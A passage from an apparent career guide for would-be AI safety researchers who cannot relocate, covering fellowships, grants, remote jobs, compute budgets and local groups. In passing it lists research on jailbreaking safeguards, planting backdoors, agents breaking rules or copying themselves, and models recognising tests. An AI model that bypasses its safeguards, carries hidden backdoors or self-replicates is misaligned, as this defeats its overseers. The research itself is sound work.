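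Graduates also estimated their chances of completing the ARENA curriculum alone, at 41.8% on average. This is not directly comparable with TARA's 90% completion rate, because TARA's participants completed only part of that curriculum. They were also guessing about something they had not tried, just after finishing a course they rated very highly. Still, the answers suggest that many of them found the fixed Saturdays useful, especially as nine of the 19 put their chances at 30% or less.

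The most serious problem is that nobody knows how the graduates would have done without TARA. The organisers could start by contacting the 25 people they turned down. Suppose ten of them had also found a fellowship or job within a year. That would be 40%, so the course could have raised the rate by at most 20 percentage points, and by less if the organisers had picked the stronger applicants. A better test would be to admit the clearly strongest applicants, draw lots among those near the cut-off, and follow everyone in the draw for a year. With courses in six or more cities, TARA may soon have enough applicants to do this.

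The best evidence for TARA so far is that 19 out of 21 people finished a demanding technical course at home, and that 45% of the participants had full-time jobs. Whether the course led to their later positions is much less certain.

### Short fellowships in Singapore and Cape Town

Someone who can leave home for three months has a chance to work beside other researchers every day. Until recently, that usually meant going to Britain or the United States, but there are now fellowships elsewhere too.

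The first Singapore AI Safety Fellowship runs from 21 September to 4 December 2026 and has no results yet. The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) pays fellows S$5,000 a month, covers their housing and travel, and provides up to US$30,000 of computing for each project. Fellows get weekly advice from a mentor and help from a research manager. The mentors come from institutions including Oxford, NUS, FAR.AI, and Tsinghua and Fudan universities in China, so fellows can build contacts they might not make in Berkeley. Applicants needed a record of strong technical work, so for most people the fellowship is a second or third step.

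The Cape Town fellowship finished in April 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes a three-month programme for ten people from countries including South Africa, Sudan, India and Brazil. They studied problems such as how an AI agent should decide whether to share private information with other agents. Their mentors worked at institutions including Google DeepMind, MIT and the University of Toronto, while local research managers helped them from week to week. The mentors did not have to move to Cape Town, but this meant that fellows did not necessarily work beside them.

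About one in 100 applicants got a place, which makes it far harder to get into than SPAR and a poor basis for a career plan.

### Who can join the programmes in the main hubs

MATS runs one of the best-known mentored research programmes. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, the next programme runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027 in Berkeley and London, for 40 hours a week. Applications closed in September. Participants can work remotely or part-time in some cases, depending on their circumstances and mentor.

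According to MATS's *Winter 2026*, staff decide on remote participation case by case, based mainly on what the mentor prefers, and many mentors are open to it when family obligations make travel difficult. In its autumn 2026 announcement, MATS described remote places as being for exceptional candidates. An applicant who needs a remote place should therefore look for mentors who already work with people remotely, and ask about it before the final stage.

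If someone cannot get a visa for Berkeley, MATS can probably support them in person in London instead. Some fellows also get an extension of 6 or 12 months, which they can spend in Berkeley, in London or working remotely. Three months in person followed by a year of remote work is promising, because collaborators who already know each other seem to lose little by working apart.

The Anthropic Fellows Program pays more but has stricter rules. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week and a Shot at an AI Career* reports that, on top of the weekly stipend, fellows get $15,000 a month for computing during the four-month programme. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) gives January 2027 as the expected start for the next group. Applicants need strong Python skills but no doctorate or publications, according to the same page.

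Anthropic's fellows may work remotely, but they must be in the United States, Britain or Canada during the programme. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows, so they must already have permission to work in one of those countries or get it themselves. A Canadian who looks after her father in Winnipeg could take part from home, but an engineer in Lagos could not.

Most of these stays are too long for the father in Warsaw, who can leave for only six weeks. ARENA's five weeks would fit, if he could take the time off work. He could also attend a workshop lasting a few days. Kairos expects to have run six of these between June and November 2026, each with about 30 people, and considers them the best way it knows to get people who already understand AI safety to start working on it full time. Kairos has an interest in thinking so, and it gives no figures to support the claim. Still, a workshop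 takes much less time than a fellowship, and it might be enough to meet a future collaborator.

### A sample year for someone with a full-time job

The plan below is for a hypothetical software developer in Manila who has a full-time job, writes good Python and has three weeks of leave a year. She wants to find out whether she is suited to safety research before she gives up her salary. The plan assumes that the programmes keep roughly the same calendar in 2027 as in 2026.

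| Period | What she does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| December to February | Revises linear algebra, statistics and deep learning; enters a weekend sprint; applies to TARA | 5 hours a week, plus one weekend |
| March to mid-June | Takes TARA and completes a project | 11 hours a week |
| Mid-June to August | Improves and publishes the project; applies to at least six SPAR projects | 4 hours a week |
| September to November | Works on a SPAR project | 10 hours a week |

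Altogether, this takes about 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work. A MATS fellow works more hours than that in three months, with experienced people nearby, so the developer should expect to learn more slowly. But she keeps her job and can stop at any point.

She takes TARA before SPAR because SPAR recommends the ARENA curriculum to technical applicants and her TARA project will give mentors something to judge. Doing both in the spring would take more than 20 hours a week on top of her job. She should choose her TARA project with SPAR in mind. If she hopes to work on AI agents in the autumn, a small test of when agents ignore instructions will help her more than another exercise from the course.

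She should save most of her leave for the SPAR project. If her mentor lives somewhere she can afford to visit, she should go in September, at the start of the project. Otherwise, she can use the leave to work on the project full time just before the final report, or to attend a workshop.

She may not get a place on either programme, so the plan needs alternatives. If TARA turns her down, she can work through the ARENA material with one or two other people on fixed Saturdays, and each of them can put down a deposit that they lose if they stop coming. If every SPAR mentor turns her down, she can send one of them her published project and offer to do a small, clearly defined follow-up. She can also apply to the next round, which will have different mentors.

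In December, she should ask her mentor whether the mentor wants to keep working with her and would recommend her for a full-time research post. If both answers are yes, she can apply for fellowships and jobs, including remote places at MATS. If the mentor is willing to continue but does not yet know her work well enough to recommend her, another six months on a harder part of the project will help her more than starting again with someone new.

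## Salaries, grants, compute and model access from the home country

The developer in Manila paid for her first year of safety research with the salary from her ordinary job. To do research full time without leaving, she needs an employer or funder that can pay someone living in the Philippines, such as a local university, her government, a foreign organisation that hires remotely, or a funder that gives grants to individuals. She also needs models to experiment on, but for most projects a newcomer can run, these cost far less than paying for her time.

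### University posts

A university is the most conventional employer. It deducts tax, usually pays into a pension, and gives its staff a contract that a landlord or bank will accept. But a professor, a company sponsor or teaching duties may limit how much of the week they can spend on safety research.

Outside money can free up some of that time. Coefficient Giving, a large American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, offers *Career development and transition funding* to people in any country. It can pay for a doctorate, a postdoctoral post, or a professor's one-year sabbatical to look for ways into AI safety. The funder may turn down students who already have equivalent funding, but it will consider those whose funding restricts their topic or obliges them to teach. For example, if a carmaker controls every topic in a computer vision group, a student there could ask Coefficient Giving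 to replace the carmaker's money, provided her professor would take her on those terms.

Funding for whole research projects is less dependable, because funders open a call for a few months and then close it. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical safety research over five months, including money to start new academic labs. In November 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding* listed open programmes for careers, events, field-building and founders of new organisations, but none for technical or governance research projects. The funder says it rarely supports unsolicited proposals.

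Other funders have been open to academics anywhere. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offered individuals and institutions computing power and up to $1 million, or more for larger projects, over one to three years. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, also open worldwide, closed on 8 August 2026. For any project that Schmidt Sciences pays for, the call capped indirect costs (the university's charges for offices and administration) at 10%. Many universities charge more, so academics should get their finance office to accept such a cap before writing the proposal.

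### Government AI safety institutes

*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) lists the members of the international network of government institutes as Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China and India, which The Indian Express also counted, are not members.

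Australia's institute is almost ideal for an Australian who can't leave home. *AI Safety Research Scientist* (2026), a January job advertisement from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, offered several research posts paying A$122,235 to A$172,828 in any of eight cities from Perth to Hobart. According to *Join the founding team*, a forum post about the same hiring round, the institute also wanted engineers and policy specialists, and staff could work remotely from anywhere in the country. Applicants had to be Australian citizens, so even long-term permanent residents could not apply.

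The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, is a larger employer. The European Commission (2026) expects to offer about 40 contract posts there in 2027, mainly in the units for AI safety and for regulation and compliance. Some are for technology specialists, and the rest are for lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. An earlier call, described in the Future of Life Institute's *The AI Office is hiring*, required EU citizenship, a thorough command of one EU language, a satisfactory command of another, and a pass in the EU's selection test for contract staff.

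The AI Office seems to have had trouble filling its posts. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the office's staff at more than 125 and reported plans to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* puts the total at 140 in 2026, about 20 fewer than planned, unless the two outlets counted differently. Qualified Europeans may therefore have a better chance of being hired than they would expect from the office's prestige. But the jobs are in Brussels, so they don't help the father in Warsaw.

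Some institutes consider residence as well as nationality. In one vacancy, the AI Security Institute in London preferred candidates who could get a security clearance that typically requires two years of living in Britain. A foreign researcher who has just finished a two-year degree there might qualify, but one applying from Lagos would be at a disadvantage even with a visa.

Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea each set their own hiring rules. Before preparing an application, a researcher should ask the national AI safety institute whether it requires citizenship, and whether it employs researchers itself or pays universities and public laboratories to do the work. If it pays others, the university or laboratory will advertise the job under its own name, as A*STAR does in Singapore.

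### Remote jobs with foreign organisations

Few research jobs are open to people anywhere in the world. In the second half of 2026, one page of the effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* listed nine technical jobs, most of them related to security. Three were remote with no stated country, two were remote only within the United States, three were in offices in London or Berkeley, and one had no stated location.

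Three out of nine is a third, but with so few posts the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 65%, even if the nine were a random sample. In the older count of 112 openings on the 80,000 Hours board, only 35 (31%) were remote or based outside San Francisco and London. That is an upper limit for jobs open worldwide on that board, because it includes office jobs in other cities. So the share open worldwide is probably below a third. Some adverts that say only "remote" will also exclude certain countries.

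A foreign organisation usually has no legal presence in the applicant's country, so the simplest way to pay her is as an independent contractor, who sends a monthly invoice and handles her own tax, pension and insurance. She normally gets no paid holiday or sick leave, and the client may be able to end the contract at short notice. If she bills at a rate of $60,000 a year, takes five unpaid weeks off, and puts 15% of her earnings into a pension and insurance, she has about $46,000 left before income tax, which is the figure to compare with a local salary.

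Contracting can also cause legal trouble. Many countries treat someone who works full time for one client, under that client's direction, as an employee, whatever the contract says. Tax authorities may then demand unpaid contributions from the client, the worker or both.

An employer of record avoids most of this. It is a company in the worker's country that formally employs her, runs the payroll and provides legally required benefits, while the foreign organisation directs her work and pays the company a fee. Some national effective altruism organisations, including one in Germany, have offered a similar service. A small non-profit may never have considered using an employer of record, so an applicant can improve her chances by naming a provider in her country and giving its price.

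Time zones restrict her choice too. Office hours in London are almost the same as in Lagos, but nine to five in San Francisco is midnight to eight in the morning in Manila during the American summer. The developer in Manila could overlap with London for three or four hours a day by working into the evening. If she joined a team in San Francisco, she would mostly have to communicate in writing, which makes it harder to get the quick corrections junior staff need.

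For security, an organisation may keep unreleased models, customers' data or details of dangerous capabilities inside one office or country, which can leave remote employees with the less interesting work. Before accepting an offer, a candidate should ask which projects she could not join from home, and whether they include her manager's.

### Grants to individuals

For years, people who wanted to do safety research independently applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made more than 820 grants, worth almost $35 million, between 2017 and its closure in 2026. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* introduces a successor from the same organisation, with a full-time team. According to *Closing the LTFF*, by the old fund's outgoing lead, its former managers will supervise the distribution of up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mainly through Lightcone Commons.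 In this new scheme, several funders choose from one pool of applications.

BlueDot Impact, which runs the introductory courses, now also gives grants. Its *Rapid Grants* are for small projects, and its *Career Transition Grants* are for people moving into the field full time.

| Funder and programme | Amount | Wait for a decision | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, rapid grants | Up to $20,000 | About 5 days | All but 23 |
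| BlueDot Impact, career transition | $20,000 to $200,000 | About 2 weeks | All but 23 |
| Coefficient Giving, career development | No fixed amount | Aims for 6 weeks | Any |
| EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* | Usually $10,000 to $150,000 | No promise yet | No list given |
| Lightcone Commons | $15–25 million in total in the first round | Rounds about every 3 months | Open to individuals and to organisations outside the US |

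BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries, including India, China, Russia, Venezuela, Myanmar and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. An engineer in Bangalore would do better to apply to Coefficient Giving. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that BlueDot would help assess these applications for several weeks, but that Coefficient Giving would still make the final decisions. Even a funder that accepts applicants from every country may take longer to pay some of them. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance warned that local rules on receiving foreign money can delay a grant.

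Most recipients get much less than the maximum. BlueDot has given $4.3 million in 1,362 rapid grants, about $3,200 each. Its 84 career transition grants average about $63,000. According to BlueDot Impact's *Grants*, applicants do not need to have taken a BlueDot course, but course participants and alumni are more likely to get a rapid grant.

The Transformative AI Fund is harder to judge because it has no record yet. It started with about $1 million, enough for 20 grants of $50,000, and is trying to raise more. Giving What We Can assessed its predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund, in 2023 but has not evaluated the new fund (*Effective Altruism Funds*). The new fund says it will respond slowly in its first months. As a rough guide, the old fund set a deadline of 15 February in *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round*, promised answers by 31 March, and expected to pay out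 most of the money by 30 April. An applicant who relies on her salary should therefore keep her job until the grant arrives.

Unlike a salary, a grant comes with no pension, sick pay or notice period. BlueDot does not employ the recipients of its career transition grants, and they must work out their own tax. They cannot have another job, even part-time, and must return any remaining money if they find a full-time one. These grants do not normally cover a master's degree or a doctorate, but Coefficient Giving's programme does.

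Grants are a good way for the security engineer in Munich, who plans never to move, to test a new career for a year, but they are poorly suited to supporting a family for a decade. The software developer in Manila could live on a grant for longer, because an amount that a funder in California considers small may cover a year's expenses in Manila.

### The case against working alone

A grant can pay for a year of research without providing a supervisor. Beginners in almost no other field are expected to choose their own questions and study them alone, and some people in AI safety doubt that many become good researchers this way. A beginner with no supervisor may spend four months on a question that an experienced researcher would have dropped in a week. One independent researcher in London, who had already spent nine months building skills, struggled to tell whether to continue with an idea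 or try another, because testing each one alone took so long.

Working alone is also risky for a career. A mediocre doctorate still ends in a degree that employers recognise. Someone who works independently for two years without producing a paper or useful software has a gap in their CV to explain, and nobody who can tell employers how well they worked.

Defenders of independent research reply that AI safety is young and has few settled methods, so an outsider may find a question that no established group is asking. They also point to people who have done good work alone. Researchers who can't get independent funding may take jobs at AI companies, even when they think another path would do more for safety.

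These replies are stronger for an experienced scientist than for a beginner. A physicist who spends six months working alone after ten years of leading projects already knows how to abandon a bad idea. A newcomer should look for supervision before she looks for money, for example by offering to pay a researcher to read her results every month. Having a supervisor may also help her get funding. In its governance call, Coefficient Giving preferred applicants working with an institution, but said that named advisers could help people without a research record.

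BlueDot's career transition grants reduce the problem by requiring weekly updates and regular check-ins. These may reveal that a project has stalled, but the person at BlueDot is unlikely to know whether an unexpected result is a discovery or a bug.

### Experiments that need little equipment

A researcher can use commercial models from almost any laptop through an application programming interface (API), which lets her program send requests to the developer's computers and receive answers for a fee. She can read the model's answers but can't see how it works inside. She can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, then examine its internal activity and train it further.

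Open Philanthropy's 2025 call described 21 areas of technical research. The examples in this table come from that list, sorted by what they require.

| What the researcher needs | Examples |
|---|---|
| Pen and paper | Theories of why trained models behave well or badly in new situations |
| A free or cheap chip | Very small models that make one puzzle about neural networks easier to study |
| API access | Finding inputs that get around safeguards; testing which rules an AI agent is willing to break |
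| An open-weight model and rented chips | Detecting misbehaviour from internal activity; removing dangerous knowledge; planting hidden backdoors and testing whether safety training removes them |
| A large computing budget | Designing and training a new kind of language model that is easier to understand |

Someone at home can work in most of these areas. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* advises participants who are waiting for a decision to start with experiments that fit on the free chip in Google Colab, an online programming tool. According to the AI Security Institute, France's institute similarly advises evaluators with few resources to work out whose decision a test will inform and which results would change it, then run a light test to see whether a bigger one is worthwhile.

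### What a small project costs

Suppose the developer in Manila wants to know whether models refuse harmful requests less often when people mix Tagalog and English. She writes 300 requests, each in an English, a Tagalog and a mixed version, and sends every version to five models four times. A sixth model grades the 18,000 answers.

API providers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. The cost in dollars is

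C = (i × pᵢ + o × pₒ) / 1,000,000

where *i* and *o* are the numbers of tokens going into and coming out of the model, and *p*ᵢ and *p*ₒ are the prices per million. The budget assumes prices of $3 and $15. Each request has 200 tokens and each answer 500, while the grading model reads 800 tokens and writes 50. Real prices vary a great deal between models, so she should put in current ones.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
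|---|---|---|
| Answers | 3.6 million tokens in, 9 million out | $146 |
| Grading | 14.4 million tokens in, 0.9 million out | $57 |
| Repeating half the work after mistakes | 50% of the first two items | $101 |
| Two people who check 300 grades each | 10 hours at $10 | $100 |
| Looking inside one open-weight model | 40 hours on a rented chip at $2.50 | $100 |
| Total | | $504 |

The last item turns the evaluation into a small interpretability project. She could train a simple classifier on the open model's internal activity to see whether the model represents a mixed-language request as harmful even when it answers. If so, the fault probably lies in how the model learnt to refuse rather than in its understanding of the language.

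The total is consistent with what BlueDot's early grantees needed. *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* reports that the first 77 grants came to just over $50,000, an average of about $650. Most paid for compute and API credits for evaluations, small training runs and replications.

Experiments on AI agents cost more, because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. If the developer gives three models 50 office tasks each and repeats every task ten times, she has 1,500 runs. If each run takes 30 steps, and the model reads 20,000 tokens and writes 500 at each step, one run costs about $2 at the same prices and the whole experiment costs about $3,000. Some providers charge less for text that the model has already read, which could reduce the bill considerably. She should test five tasks before running the whole experiment.

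Her living costs are still likely to be the largest expense. If she needs $1,500 a month and works on the language project for three months, they come to $4,500, about nine times the cost of the experiments. A rapid grant can cover both. She should read each provider's rules before she begins, since sending thousands of harmful requests could get her account suspended.

### What only a laboratory can do

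Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones in capability. Someone who studies the inside of open models will usually be further behind than that, because the largest ones need many chips and a researcher with a small budget has to use a smaller model.

Results from small models can still carry over to larger ones, as the best training methods from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents did. But the strongest models may behave in ways that small ones cannot, such as recognising that they are being tested, and researchers can study those behaviours only in models that show them.

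Outsiders cannot examine a closed model's internal activity, change how its developer trains it, or read the records of how millions of people use it. They also rarely get to test a model before release, when the results could still delay it.

Access to the strongest models of 2026 is limited even after release. Axios reported in September that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe. A person working alone in Lagos is unlikely to get such an offer, and without one she could not measure how dangerous these capabilities are.

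A job at a government institute can solve part of this problem. Agence Europe reports that, from August 2026, the EU's AI Office would be able to demand access to models. Everyone else needs a collaborator who has access. A researcher at home could develop a test on open models, publish it in a form that others can run easily, and ask someone at an AI company or an institute to try it on a model she can't use.

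### Governance research

Governance researchers need little computing power, but nationality affects their prospects more. *AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans*, an anonymous forum post from around 2020, argues that nationality hardly matters for research jobs, because research credentials and contacts count everywhere. It matters more for government jobs, which have citizenship and clearance rules, and the post would not generally recommend that a Dane enter German foreign policy.

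Contacts among officials are most useful in the country where a person made them. Knowing the right civil servants in Berlin helps a researcher much less with a job application in Washington. This is an advantage for researchers who can't move. They can meet officials repeatedly over several years, read drafts in the local language and learn which ministry really makes the decisions, while a visiting expert from a hub starts without those contacts or that knowledge.

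How much this achieves depends on what her government can do. The forum post rated careers in American national security policy above European ones because the United States has more global influence and the leading AI companies. That judgement predates the AI Act, which, according to Transformer, lets the AI Office fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. Kenya's government is less powerful, but Kenya is the only African member of the institutes' network, and a researcher in Nairobi would have few competitors in advising the government on AI.

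In 2020, Cecil Abungu used a Coefficient Giving grant to move from constitutional law into AI governance by spending six months with each of two research organisations. A second grant has supported his doctorate at Cambridge while he works with the Initiative for Longtermism in Africa, which trains researchers and engages with policymakers on the continent.

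## Starting a local AI safety group or research centre

A researcher with funding and a model to experiment on may still have nobody nearby who can read a draft. If her city has no suitable group, she can start one. A reading group is the easiest to run, a taught course or a shared office is harder, and a research organisation is by far the hardest. All of them take time from her own research, and some bring her little benefit.

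### Reading groups and taught courses

A reading group needs a room, a paper and a few people who keep coming. One meeting in Cape Town, *Reading Group & Discussion*, had 45 minutes of silent reading followed by 45 minutes of discussion, so nobody had to prepare. Five people attended another, AI Safety South Africa's *Reading Group & Discussion* on an AI governance paper.

A group of this size might take its founder three hours a week. She gets readers for her drafts and perhaps a co-author, but if everyone is a beginner, nobody can tell her when her research question is bad. Reading groups easily fade when the founder gets busy, because no one else is used to choosing papers or booking the room. They can also meet for years without anyone starting a project. One remedy is to have members present their own work. At the end of 2025, fifteen people attended AI Safety South Africa's *Community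 Update & Lightning Talks*, which included a talk on steering a language model by changing its internal activity and another on cheaper ways to test whether AI agents could copy themselves.

The founder of a local group can borrow a curriculum for a taught course but has to find people to lead the discussions. In 2025, volunteers in East Africa received more than 150 applications for a course on technical safety and governance. According to *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)*, a funding request on Manifund, a website where small projects look for donors, they had enough volunteers to take only 40 people, of whom 22 finished. Several graduates had promising projects, but the organisers had no time or money to help complete them. The founders had paid for everything themselves. They asked for between $500 and $5,000, and warned that the group might otherwise become inactive.

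Volunteers are hard to keep without pay. Leo Hyams's group in Cape Town ran a pilot course that 76 people completed, with 18 volunteers leading discussions. His funding appeal, *Paying our teaching assistants for an AISF course*, then asked donors for $220 per volunteer, or $3,960 in total, and raised nothing.

Teaching helps a founder's research if she is still learning the subject, because students ask about the parts she has not understood. It also shows her who in the city is good at the subject. After the second or third round of teaching, she learns less and most of the work is administration.

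### Shared offices and research organisations

A shared office is the closest substitute for a hub. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, a forum post, describes a space that could house independent researchers, students, new organisations and remote staff, and serve as a base for local events. A founder who works there can ask colleagues questions every day.

The founder of a shared office has to pay the rent whether or not people come. Suppose an office with ten desks costs $3,000 a month. Split among ten people, that is $300 each, but split among three it is $1,000 each, and the office feels empty enough that they may prefer to work at home. The safest first tenants are people who already have a salary from elsewhere. A founder who knows only students and volunteers would do better to borrow a university room one day a week until she can name eight or ten regular users.

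A research organisation needs money for several years, somebody experienced enough to lead projects, and a legal body that can receive grants and employ people. A new group can avoid setting up its own legal body at first by using a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that accepts and manages money on its behalf. According to the donation page *AI Safety South Africa*, an American organisation called Ashgro does this for the Cape Town group. The budget for one of the group's programmes allots 8% to Ashgro's fee.

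The founder of a research organisation can choose its research questions and hire collaborators, which no other arrangement in this chapter allows, but she risks no longer doing research herself. SASH's *Head of Operations*, a 2026 job advertisement from the Singapore AI Safety Hub, lists work that somebody has to do once an organisation has about ten staff: payroll, expenses, performance reviews, security, visa sponsorship, a charity registration in Britain and decisions about offices in two countries. The advertisement gives a likely salary of $125,000 to $175,000 or more. A founder who cannot afford to hire someone for this work will do much of it herself.

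### Singapore, Cape Town and Brazil

The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) opened in early 2025 as a space for shared work and events. At its launch party, attended by 112 people, members from organisations including FAR.AI, Apart Research and Truthful AI gave short talks, so many of its first users already had employers. Another 67 people registered for *Intro to AI Safety*, SASH's evening for beginners.

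Its founder, Miro Plueckebaum, was also experienced. According to SCAI's *Miro Plueckebaum* (2025), a conference profile from that April, he had seven years' experience in corporate AI governance and product management, and was dividing his time between the hub and a post at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended $336,000 for the hub, $36,000 of it on condition that other donors also contributed.

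SASH says it has grown from 1.2 to 10 full-time-equivalent staff since December 2025 and expects to have 20 within months. It has published research on cyber risk and AI agents with the governments of Singapore and South Korea, as well as independent safety tests of a leading Chinese model. It estimates that 80% of its main achievements came in the last eight months.

SASH also became less local as it grew. Plueckebaum now lives mainly in London, some of the staff work remotely, and the organisation is registering a British charity and planning a more global name. It still intends to open a permanent Singapore office for up to 40 people. That makes it a possible employer for researchers in Singapore, but they may want to check how many of the people they hope to work with will be based there.

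AI Safety South Africa grew out of courses. Hyams's group, then called AI Safety Cape Town, went on to run two with more than 100 participants each. By autumn 2025 it had an operations team of three and had received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for general costs and $134,000 from Britain's AI Security Institute for research on evaluations, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. The Cape Town fellowship began in January 2026. When the organisers asked for donations, they wanted 12 to 15 fellows but had money for only six, and they eventually took ten.

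The group has drawn on nearby universities, which can lend a small organisation researchers, rooms and a name that officials recognise. The University of Cape Town was a partner in the fellowship. The Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University describes a joint workshop it held with the group in March 2026, where researchers presented work on safety and governance. A professor who is willing to book a room may help a new group more than a small grant would.

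Condor Camp, in Brazil, started with students instead of researchers, bringing talented undergraduates together for short residential camps about threats to humanity's future. It focused more on AI safety from 2023. Open Philanthropy recommended $301,197 for it that June and a further $652,465 a year later (*Condor Camp*, 2024). By late 2024 it had run three camps for Brazilian students.

Manifund's *AI Safety Camp South Africa Condor Camp* reports the organisers' follow-up surveys, which 70% of alumni answered. Only 4% had what the organisers called AI safety positions, a category that included places on SPAR, the part-time remote programme. Another 23% were doing some safety research and 25% were helping to build local communities. Two students wrote a handbook on interpretability and started a class on it at FGV, their university in Rio de Janeiro. FGV reports that two of its students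 who had attended earlier camps came back as a mentor and a facilitator.

In November 2024, Condor took the camp to South Africa, where it spent $61,004 on 24 participants. One of its leaders had left before the camp, so the South African partners took on more of the operations. Participants later founded safety groups at the universities of Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. During the week, the number who saw lack of knowledge as an obstacle fell from 15 to 8, but the number worried about funding doubled from 5 to 10 as they learnt what else stood in their way. The organisers had planned for this kind of problem by offering small project grants and asking the Cape Town group to support participants afterwards, which would not have been possible in a city with no permanent group.

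### Working where there are few peers

In 2026, an organiser in Ibadan, Nigeria, described doing AI safety work with almost no funding or community. By the organiser's count, no more than ten people in Africa were doing such work, and most of them had other jobs. AI Safety Nigeria, where the organiser helps teach governance, has since asked donors on Manifund to cover basic costs such as refreshments and students' transport.

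Someone who replied to the organiser pointed to several African groups, including ILINA, the research programme where Cecil Abungu works; the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security in Cape Town; and the Centre for AI Security and Access (CASA). The organiser knew the first two but had not heard of CASA, and concluded that much of the problem was that people could not see one another's work. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $369,000 for ILINA and $325,000 for CASA. A researcher who believes she is alone should spend a week looking for groups in her region before founding a new one. The engineer in Lagos, for instance, could offer to run a technical course for AI Safety Nigeria, so she would not have to build an audience herself.

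Working far from a hub can also suggest research questions. The Ibadan organiser builds language tools for speakers of Yoruba, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, and often finds that what models have learnt about mental distress from Western data is wrong for West Africa. Few researchers in Berkeley would notice such errors or know how to test for them.

#### Advice from 2023, and what has changed

In 2023, one of the people behind Condor Camp advised organisers in low- and middle-income countries with practically no AI safety community to start by training a small group of colleagues, without much publicity. The same person recommended showing plans to experienced people before putting months into them, and approaching ministers or other powerful people only after building a track record and getting good feedback.

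The main reason for caution was the risk to the field's reputation. Many groups want to talk to officials about AI, so an official who has one amateurish meeting about safety can listen to somebody else from then on. The field had just been through a bad period after FTX collapsed. Professors and other experts in Brazil, India and Mexico had told newcomers that AI safety resembled a doomsday cult and was not rigorous, which put some of them off.

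The writer also worried about where trainees end up. Some people who trained abroad for safety work then joined capabilities teams, and a course may also attract people who only ever wanted to build AI products. The most talented students might have found opportunities abroad without a local group, in which case the group can't take credit for them. The writer was unsure about all this advice, and thought organisers might instead need to move faster while the public was paying attention.

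Some of that has changed, and governments now fund this kind of work. UCT News' *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* reports that the University of Cape Town and the Global Centre on AI Governance launched the African Hub in September 2025. UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists a Canadian public research funder and Britain's foreign ministry as the hub's backers, and says an honours course in AI safety is planned. SASH was working with officials within about a year and a half of opening. Organisers may therefore meet officials much earlier than the 2023 advice assumed, but SASH had staff with experience in government and at the United Nations. The order of steps in that advice still makes sense for a beginner.

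The risk that participants will use their training to do capabilities work has probably not shrunk, because AI companies have far more money to hire them. An organiser can at least ask participants a year later where they work, and publish the results even if they are embarrassing.

### How much research time organising takes

Organisers often run out of time before they run out of money or good applicants. The organiser of the weekend research sprint in Bogotá had never attended such an event, prepared it in six weeks, and received 179 applications. In *Running the Bogota Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, the organiser concludes that time was the limit, because all the work had to fit into nights and weekends. AI tools cost $329, almost a tenth of the budget, and helped with many critical tasks, but the organiser was still short of time.

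Hyams's career shows that one person can run a local group and do research. He describes himself as a machine-learning research engineer who does contract and grant-funded work alongside running AI Safety South Africa. He was lead author of a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper on predicting how well AI systems will perform on long tasks, and he led a team of four that completed four paid assignments for Britain's AI Security Institute. AI Safety South Africa probably gives him people to discuss his research with, since one talk at its year-end meeting was on a similar subject to his paper. It is impossible to know how much more he would have published if he hadn't run the group.

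A rough calculation shows when organising is worth the time. Suppose the engineer in Lagos spends one day a week on a yearly course that 22 people finish, as in East Africa. Suppose also that 4% of them get safety positions, as at Condor Camp, and that a fifth of those would not have done so without the course, which is close to BlueDot's estimate for its own students. The number of extra people entering the field each year is then

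22 × 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.18

or about one every six years. Over those six years, she gives up a little more than one full year of research. The course is worthwhile if the extra person does more good than she would have done in that year, which is quite likely if they stay in the field.

The result depends heavily on the 4% figure, which comes from a residential camp for selected students. If only 1% of her students get safety positions, she adds one person about every 23 years and gives up more than four and a half years of research to do it, not counting the volunteers' time. An extra person who ends up in capabilities work might cancel the benefit.

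The calculation leaves out how much the group helps the founder's own research, which she can influence. A seminar where members criticise one another's drafts or a weekend sprint on a question she is already studying helps her research. A monthly social evening with an outside speaker helps much less. She can also limit the research time she loses by deciding in advance how many hours to spend on the group and finding a co-organiser before the first course begins, instead of waiting until she is exhausted.

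### Whether there should be more hubs

*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* begins its case with mid-career people. The post lists North American cities with many technology workers but no AI safety hub, including Seattle, Montreal and Atlanta. A 45-year-old engineer in one of these cities can change careers more easily if there are safety jobs and colleagues nearby. SASH is some evidence for this, because over 70% of its staff had other careers before AI safety, though some of them may have moved or work remotely.

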